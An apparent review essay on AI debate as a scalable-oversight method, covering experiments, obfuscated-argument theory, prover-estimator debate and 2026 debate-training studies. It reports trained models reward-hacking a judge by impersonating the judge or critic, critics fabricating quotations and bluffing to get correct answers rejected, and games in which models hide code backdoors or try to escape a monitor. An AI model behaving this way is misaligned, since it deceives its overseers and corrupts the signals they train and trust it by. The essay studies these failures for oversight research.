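Defenders of the hidden-story experiments can reply that many real overseers are in the same position as a judge who can't see the story. Nobody who reviews a million lines of code will read them all. Irving and colleagues had such cases in mind from the start, including a picture of the sky with ten billion pixels and the question of which article on the internet about cats is best. In both cases, debaters would show the judge only the parts that matter. Michael and colleagues found it promising that judges needed to see so little of each story.

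This is a good reply, because finding the right evidence in a huge amount of material would be valuable in itself. But software had checked every quotation against the story for the QuALITY judges, and real overseers may lack that advantage. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Software can confirm that a quoted line of code exists, but that doesn't show whether the line is safe. And when a claim rests on a model's general knowledge, there may be no text to quote.

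Real overseers can also usually look some things up themselves. The judges in both studies by Parrish and colleagues could do this, and the arguments did not help them.

### A consultant who must argue for the wrong answer

The studies with hidden stories mainly compared debate with consultancy, so their conclusions depend on what the consultant does. Michael and colleagues introduced the version in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. The even split also makes consultancy comparable with debate, because a judge who guesses at random scores 50% in both.

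But the split weakens consultancy a great deal. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer. In half of these consultancies, nobody does. Suppose a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time, whatever the consultant argues. With an even split, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

Now suppose the consultant can choose its own answer and is right 84% of the time. The same judge, with the same bad habit, scores

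0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%

Michael said in his talk that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues showed this habit, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. That would explain most of the gap between its 54% accuracy with consultancy and its 76% with debate.

Kenton and colleagues call the even split a weak baseline, and they also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. As the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. They compared open consultancy with a version of debate in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. These changes in instructions reversed the ranking of the two methods on the questions with a hidden article, where judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. On the other questions,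 the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

But debate has an important advantage that overall accuracy doesn't show. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. They also rejected more of the right answers. Because the AI was usually right, these extra rejections affected overall accuracy more than the extra errors caught. In training, though, wrong approvals can do harm out of proportion to their number.

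The even split also has an advantage. Models will be wrong more often on tasks harder than these, and a consultant that always tries to be right can't show what happens when a consultant isn't trying to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. The most useful comparison probably lets the consultant choose its answer, then reports the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong choices.

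Judges' accuracy before they hear any arguments is also a useful baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a more natural task involving a topic on which many already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but debate improved people's accuracy by only about seven points over their initial judgements.

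### Code and puzzles in full view

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to problems with nothing hidden from the judge and compared debate with open consultancy. They also changed the debate format. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a copy of the same model, the critic, read it and could agree or disagree. Each then made two speeches, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, and neither method required a model to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

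They used 976 programming contest problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce exactly the right grid for a new case. The models of the time solved about 60% to 74% of the problems when they acted as debaters, and the judges solved fewer.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 75% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 43% because it never catches a mistake.

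The table below gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
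| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped on three pairings. On the other two, the results rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points. Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%.

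These gains can't come from retrieving hidden evidence, because there was none. The retrieval explanation fits the QuALITY results well but doesn't account for everything debate can do. Elasky and colleagues don't try to explain why they found gains where Kenton and colleagues found few. They used newer models, different tasks and a critic that could agree, and any of these differences might be responsible.

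The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt and model. For the first pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests, which seems to have made it reject too many right answers when there was no critic. Using the larger Qwen model as the judge, with the original prompt, cut the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance. In each case, scores with consultancy rose while scores with debate hardly moved.

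### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer, and the judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check.

For example, one of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n and tried to build a tree for the rest. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and a trivial case, then approved it. When a critic was added, it pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then worked through a tree with three nodes, for which the total must be at least 5, and found that the program accepted an impossible total.

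On another problem, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge answered with a table describing a special case for zero that the program didn't have, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

The two pairings that showed no gain met neither part of the condition. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than one point. In all five pairings, models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain.

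Where debate helped, the judge's final accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. This explains why a better judge gained so little, since it was already close to the critic's level. The result therefore depends heavily on the critic being honest and well informed. The prompts for the programming problems described the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides could win, so these critics had little reason to mislead.

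The later speeches added nothing measurable. On the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Stopping after one critique would take much less compute, but it would leave no chance to answer mistaken criticisms, which is one purpose of debate. Rebuttals had little to correct on these three pairings because the critic objected to a right answer in only 0.8% to 3.5% of cases. They could matter more on tasks where objections are often mistaken, and they might also be useful in training, which this study didn't test.

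Elasky and colleagues call the two-part condition a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. A measure that ranked five pairings at random would put the three successes on top one time in ten, and the team had also looked at other measures that didn't fit. Because the two parts failed together, nobody can tell whether the failure of one alone would have prevented a gain. The figures for how often judges checked claims also come from a single AI reviewer, and no human checked its labels.

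### From exact answers to fuzzy ones

Elasky and colleagues hope debate can help with work such as designing experiments, where a critic might point out a confound the judge would have missed. They say they have not tested this. Their choice of tasks gives some idea of what could go wrong.

They had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks. The judge approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests when it saw a debate, and 30% when it saw only the answer (its false-positive rate). Many of these answers were arguably fine. One task is to produce a series of dates, and its instructions describe both the first and last day as included. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge agreed, but the correct number under the test was nine. An automated review found problems in 646 of the tasks, most often ambiguous instructions.

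The researchers cleaned up BigCodeBench and ran their main experiments on tasks with more reliable answers. This was sensible, because otherwise they would have been measuring faults in the tests. But removing the disagreement from a fuzzy task would turn it into a different task.

The remaining mistakes on the puzzles are also a warning. In at least 89% of the wrong approvals, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it without properly testing the rule itself. Critics who approved wrong answers mostly made the same mistake. Physicists in 1880 could have made it too, by checking a paper on the aether against aether theory without properly testing the theory.

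Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a small sample with known answers before using debate on a new kind of work. Transcripts make it fairly easy to see whether the judge checks claims for itself, even on a fuzzy task. It is much harder to establish whether the critic is more accurate on such a task, because the answers would have to come from experts and the test would have the same blind spot as sandwiching.

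## Long arguments: a failure found with people, and simulations built to study scale

In the most successful debates about code, the critic named a specific fault and the judge checked it. This can't happen if the critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often produce such arguments.

Their debaters and judges were people, and the questions were physics problems. They chose judges who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the debaters had a real advantage in ability. The debaters made short claims and objections. Each round continued with a single disputed claim, until they reached one the judge could decide.

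Barnes and Christiano fixed several early problems. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later give it whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. They also appointed someone to settle what each physics question meant, to avoid debates about definitions. Like the clean-up of BigCodeBench, this removed a difficulty that would remain in many fuzzy tasks.

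### An error that nobody can find

They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases.

Someone can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the error in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test proves is not prime. A dishonest debater insists that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is vastly harder than running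 the test.

They don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. In the physics debates, the bad arguments were harder to tell from good ones. Barnes and Christiano could construct such bad arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

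The basic method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. If A is true, only the second claim is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, only the first is wrong, because logic counts "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. So nobody who is unsure about A can tell which claim is wrong.

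The debater can then split both claims in a similar way, which gives four claims with one error, then eight with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is wrong.

The debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this subclaim, then for another that supports it, and so on. Each time, the debater either ends up defending something true or gains a false premise to use later.

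### What a judge learns from one step

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must hold. The judge begins with a 50% probability that the argument is sound and a 50% probability that it contains exactly one error, at an unknown step. The judge picks a step at random and checks it perfectly.

If the argument is sound, the step will certainly pass. If it is flawed, the step will still pass 99.9% of the time. After one pass, the probability that the argument is flawed is therefore

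0.5 × 0.999 / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5) = 49.97%

The judge has learned almost nothing. Checking more steps helps only slowly:

| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.97% |
| 100 | 47.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% |
| 900 | 9.1% |
| 950 | 4.8% |

In debate, the honest opponent is supposed to point to the bad step so that the judge doesn't have to search for it. Here the opponent can only guess which step is bad, so the opponent's choice helps the judge no more than a random one would.

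Real judges also make mistakes and, as with Ought's film reviews, every extra step is another chance to reject a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this problem in two honest arguments that they had only partly written out. The two debaters' probabilities for a final claim were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

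Spot checks work much better when a wrong conclusion requires many errors. If 200 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong, a judge who checked 20 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough that a few errors don't matter. They believe no such argument supports many important decisions.

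Making the debaters write out the whole argument in advance may not solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version the system itself can follow is short. If the argument is short enough to write out and check in full, the judge hardly needs a debate.

Another remedy is to let the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. This could work where, as with RSA-2048, there is a reason the judge can follow, but often there won't be one. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach is needlessly messy only from having solved many similar problems, and would find it hard to prove this to a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and roundabout, because the debater has to replace intuitions with explicit steps.

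The evidence consists of worked examples, without error rates. Readers asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but the team had not tested this systematically. So the study shows that the failure can occur in natural-language debates between people, but gives little evidence about how often it would occur between AI systems.

### Why small puzzles do not show this failure

In a small puzzle, the judge or the experimenter can check every step and find any error. Making the puzzle longer doesn't necessarily make errors harder to find. For example, suppose a dishonest debater gives a wrong answer for 63 shuffles in the shuffling puzzle that Christiano and colleagues used for amplification. The opponent asks where the item was after 32 shuffles and, if able to work out the right position, knows which half contains the error. Choosing a half in this way six times narrows the disagreement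 to a single shuffle, which the judge can look up. A million shuffles would take about 20 choices.

The opponent wins so easily because it can answer every subquestion. An obfuscated argument requires subquestions that neither debater can answer and some other way to know that the conclusion is false. RSA-2048 and the physics problems meet both conditions, and all of them have known answers. A crisp task can therefore expose the failure if the experimenter chooses it for that purpose.

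The debate experiments on stories and code were not chosen for that purpose. A short quotation could often settle a question about a story, and in the code and puzzle debates where the critic helped, its opening statement was usually enough. These successes are reassuring about errors that a critic can find, but they don't show what happens when the critic misses an error.

### A debate in which one side only gives probabilities

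*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new debate rules to deal with the problem. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the error.

They compare this to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a large change can still judge that a certain part probably has one and ask for tests. The author then has to supply enough evidence to make the code believable.

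The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that they agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The rules then work out what these imply for the claim above.
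4. If the new figure has moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from there.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the estimator's probability is compared with that verdict.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim 80% and the prover calls this too high. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims imply only 60%, the prover gains 0.2 times the weight for that round. The weights increase each round, so a prover that has been honest throughout can recover earlier losses once the estimator has to give accurate figures or face the human judge.

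Suppose the 1,000-step argument with one hidden error is split into ten parts three times over, down to single steps. The estimator can identify the argument as wrong but can't locate the error. It can give a 90% chance of being correct to each of the ten parts, 99% to each piece of the part that the prover picks, and 99.9% to each single step. These estimates are consistent because the estimator also reports that at most one part is wrong. If it treated the ten 90% estimates as independent, the chance that all ten parts are correct would be 35%, so it has to account for correlated errors.

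The prover has no reply that gains it anything on average. If it says that 99.9% is too low for the step it has reached, it gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is sound and loses 0.999 in the one case where the step is wrong. The gains and losses cancel, so hiding the error no longer helps the prover.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and split the claim in a stable way earns at least a certain positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator with a limited multiple of the prover's computing power that keeps the prover's average reward roughly in line with how often its answers are right. If the conditions hold on almost all questions and training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover will answer almost all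 of them correctly.

This improves on the original theory of debate, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. But the limited multiple can still be very large. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

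The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It also assumes that the person's verdict in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems still to solve.

### Stable arguments, and how to recognise one

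An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition after finding that the one in an earlier version of their paper made their main theorem wrong.

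Their example is whether most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. Ten of those 40, or one in four, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 4%.

If only 31 of the 60 studies favour the drug, reversing one of them removes the majority, and ρ is 31. In an argument where all 1,000 steps must hold, ρ is 1,000, so the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

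When an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. That is fair, but much of the original difficulty remains. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments were also long, and one error in any of many places could undermine them, so the protocol would probably reject them along with the dishonest ones.

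People also can't easily tell in advance whether a real question has a stable argument. The two drug examples involve the same question and the same number of studies, and differ only in the findings. Stability is defined in terms of the correct answers to the subclaims, which people lack on a hard-to-supervise task. Many fuzzy questions also have no agreed rule, such as a majority vote, for combining the evidence. And the condition has to hold at every split the debate might reach, so an argument that looks stable at the top can fail the condition because of a single step far down.

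Still, the theory suggests that fuzzy questions may sometimes suit the protocol better than crisp ones. A mathematical proof fails if one line is wrong, whereas a scientific conclusion may rest on many partly independent results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. If they are right, tests on proofs would underestimate how well the protocol works on arguments from evidence.

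### From the rules to a trained model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models under these rules. They used questions from QuALITY, the story collection from earlier debate studies, and began with a model of only one billion parameters in both roles. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly do better.

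Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, but their results don't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The debates were short and the researchers planted no hidden errors, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation.

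But Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give another reason to worry about learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that most debate theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In their model, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. The researchers construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. With d = 10, each additional wrong verdict can therefore add several mistakes. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real debates resemble them.

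### Simulated mathematics and simulated arguments

Experiments with known answers are usually limited to problems that people or current models can solve. Proofs cover problems of any size, but only under assumptions, such as stability, that are hard to check. A 2026 proposal for synthetic scalable oversight is meant to avoid both limits by simulating the structure of a problem without its content.

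Its developers have tried this on mathematics. They generate a random network of imaginary theorems, each secretly true or false. Links show how much one proof would help with another. Small AI agents explore the network and can try to prove a theorem, think up a new one, estimate whether one is true, or share results with other agents. The aim is to settle certain target theorems quickly.

The agents don't need to understand language, so they can be tiny. The models had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of full training runs took minutes on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The developers could therefore quickly try different reward mechanisms, which are rules for how agents earn rewards. A computer search over about 4,000 mechanisms found one that settled targets faster than three the developers designed by hand: a shared reward for the whole team, a prediction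 market, and a reward for proving anything at all. The winning mechanism is a small neural network, and the developers can't easily explain how it works.

The best argument for this approach is that experimenters can make the problem as large as they like and still know the answer. A method that works with 50 claims might fail with 50,000, and no experiment on exam questions would reveal that. To study obfuscated arguments, researchers could hide one error in increasingly large networks of claims and see when debaters stop finding it. This would be impractical with human debates or today's benchmarks.

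So far, though, the debate versions are only proposals, and the results are about cooperation between agents that prove theorems. The simulation determines whether a proof succeeds, so no agent can win by persuading a judge of something false.

In the simplest of these, the network consists of claims, and its links represent how the judge thinks the claims relate to one another. Two debaters take turns revealing claims, and the judge estimates the answer from those revealed. The correct answer is defined as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every claim. The simulation therefore measures whether a short debate is a good substitute for a complete one. It can't detect a misconception that the judge would still hold after a complete debate.

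The simplest version also gives the debaters unlimited computing power and lets them see the whole network. Obfuscated arguments couldn't occur in this version, because they depend on the debaters not knowing where the error is. The developers say they could relax the assumption that debaters have these advantages, and any study of long arguments would have to.

They consider the choice of random network the most important and most difficult part of the method. A debate method might work very well when arguments form tight clusters but badly otherwise. Real data can help shape the network, but existing collections are selective. A library of computer-checked mathematics leaves out duplicate proofs and useless theorems. A simulation needs useless theorems, because otherwise rewarding agents for proving anything at all would look like a good idea. Asking language models to list related statements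 gives a less selective sample but costs much more.

The developers want to see whether simulated debates rank debate methods in the same order as natural-language debates do on questions with known answers. This is the most important test, and it has not been run yet. They would need to compare more than a few methods, since two rankings of three methods agree by chance one time in six. A close match would be strong evidence for the simulation on problems small enough for people to test. For larger problems, researchers would still have to assume that real arguments keep the same structure as they grow.

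### From a counting game to four oversight games

The problem can grow, and so can the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap by having language models play games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They measured skill at each game with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They measured general ability with a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers.

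They began with a toy game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it. Skill at the game was flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, then levelled off once the programs played perfectly.

They then moved to four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides unwanted behaviour in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor.

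The toy game suggested a general shape for the curves but couldn't predict which side would benefit more from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, the overseers improved while the other side stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster. Results also varied with the questions within Debate, where neither side improved much on one of the four question sets.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still, with every step having to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is by far the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

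These figures assume that the trends continue in straight lines, even though skill in the toy game levelled off. They also assume that the steps are independent, but a mistake in supervising one model could make the next step more likely to fail.

Stronger attackers in Backdoor Code did better because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. The attacker had to supply an input that triggered the backdoor, so one side always knew how to expose the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, neither side knows how to do this, so a wider gap in ability could have quite different effects.

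## Training debaters on mathematics: two 2026 studies with different outcomes

In the code and puzzle debates where a critic helped, nobody had trained the critic to win. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and a critic that mostly raises fair objections may learn through training to raise whatever objections win, fair or not.

Early work on trained debaters used stories that the judge couldn't see, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported gains in that setting in 2024. In 2026, two teams trained debaters on mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. Both teams' models got better at solving the problems. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable in one study, but in the other the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

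### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The same model played both the proposer, which wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic, which argued against that solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards.

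The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 minus that share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, for example, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer without a critic by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using the judge's verdicts on its solutions as the reward. They also trained a proposer on the known answers, as an approximate ceiling. The proposer started slightly less accurate than the judge at solving the problems but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

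To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A judge scores 1 if its verdicts are all correct and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth.

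Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives it an MCC of 0.63. The proposer then learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96 although it solves no more problems than before, and the judge's MCC falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

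### Two points of accuracy, and a peak that lasts

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

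With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. That peak was about two percentage points higher than without a critic, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the known answers. The 45% figure is uncertain, partly because the accuracy from training on the known answers, 77.30%, comes from a single run. If that accuracy were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the figure would be 66%. These intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

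Comparing peak accuracy favors the method without a critic, because a developer can stop training at the peak only by checking accuracy against known answers. On a fuzzy task, the developer would see the reward rising and would probably keep training past the peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lasting peak more important than the extra two points, which seems right.

To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This may partly explain why accuracy held up, since a proposer that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because when the researchers matched debaters from slightly different stages of training, neither side was clearly still improving after about 40% of the run, yet accuracy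 held up. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would have been a useful check.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The results above come from critics limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed, and they think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

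The limit didn't make the critic honest. In one version of its instructions, the critic was an "Honest Broker" that had to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way under instructions to attack. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

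Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept some lying by the critic because they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. It doesn't matter that the critic sometimes lies if the proposer learns to write solutions that survive its attacks. This defence of the method is reasonable, but a 150-word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

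The critic's ability to find errors doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

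They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy reached under the normal judge without a reply. The reply had made no difference under the normal judge, so the value of an extra round may depend on the judge.

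The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often made up quotations from the solution and the proposer replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with the proposer's reply than without it.

### The same game on easier problems

The other team used only the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model. Debates had either two turns (a solution and a critique) or four (adding a rebuttal and then a final statement from the critic).

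The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. Under the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the known answers, as the researchers had hoped. But in the four-turn debates, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

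These results come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The accuracy gain is therefore tentative, but the transcripts show quite clearly what the critic was doing.

A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its right answers, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four of eight attempts are right, and the judge accepts 15% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.10. Right attempts score 0.05 above that on average and wrong ones 0.05 below, so training still favours right answers.

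Elasky and colleagues similarly point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. This difference helps explain why false rejections did little visible harm to the proposer in the MATH study, while false approvals ruined the proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic. A study that reports only the proposer's accuracy could therefore fail to show that the judge was badly misled.

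### Was the dataset too easy?

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to saturation, which occurs when models already do so well on a task that a method has little room to improve them. They say Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that judging the solutions was also too easy. They think this led the other team to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and let their debaters reason at length.

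Saturation could plausibly encourage bluffing. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic has a real error to report in only one debate in 20, and can win the other 19 only by misleading the judge. At 75% accuracy, one debate in four contains a real error. A critic with little room to reason will also miss more of the real errors.

But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same behaviour on their own harder problems. Their critic dominated the judge when the critic had no word limit, and bluffed its way through debates when the judge was weak. Removing the word limit or using a weaker judge didn't make the problems easier. The near-perfect judging in the MATH study also came from a stronger judge, the debaters' own base model, which the team used in some runs. The critic's tactics worked faster and better on the weaker Llama judge.

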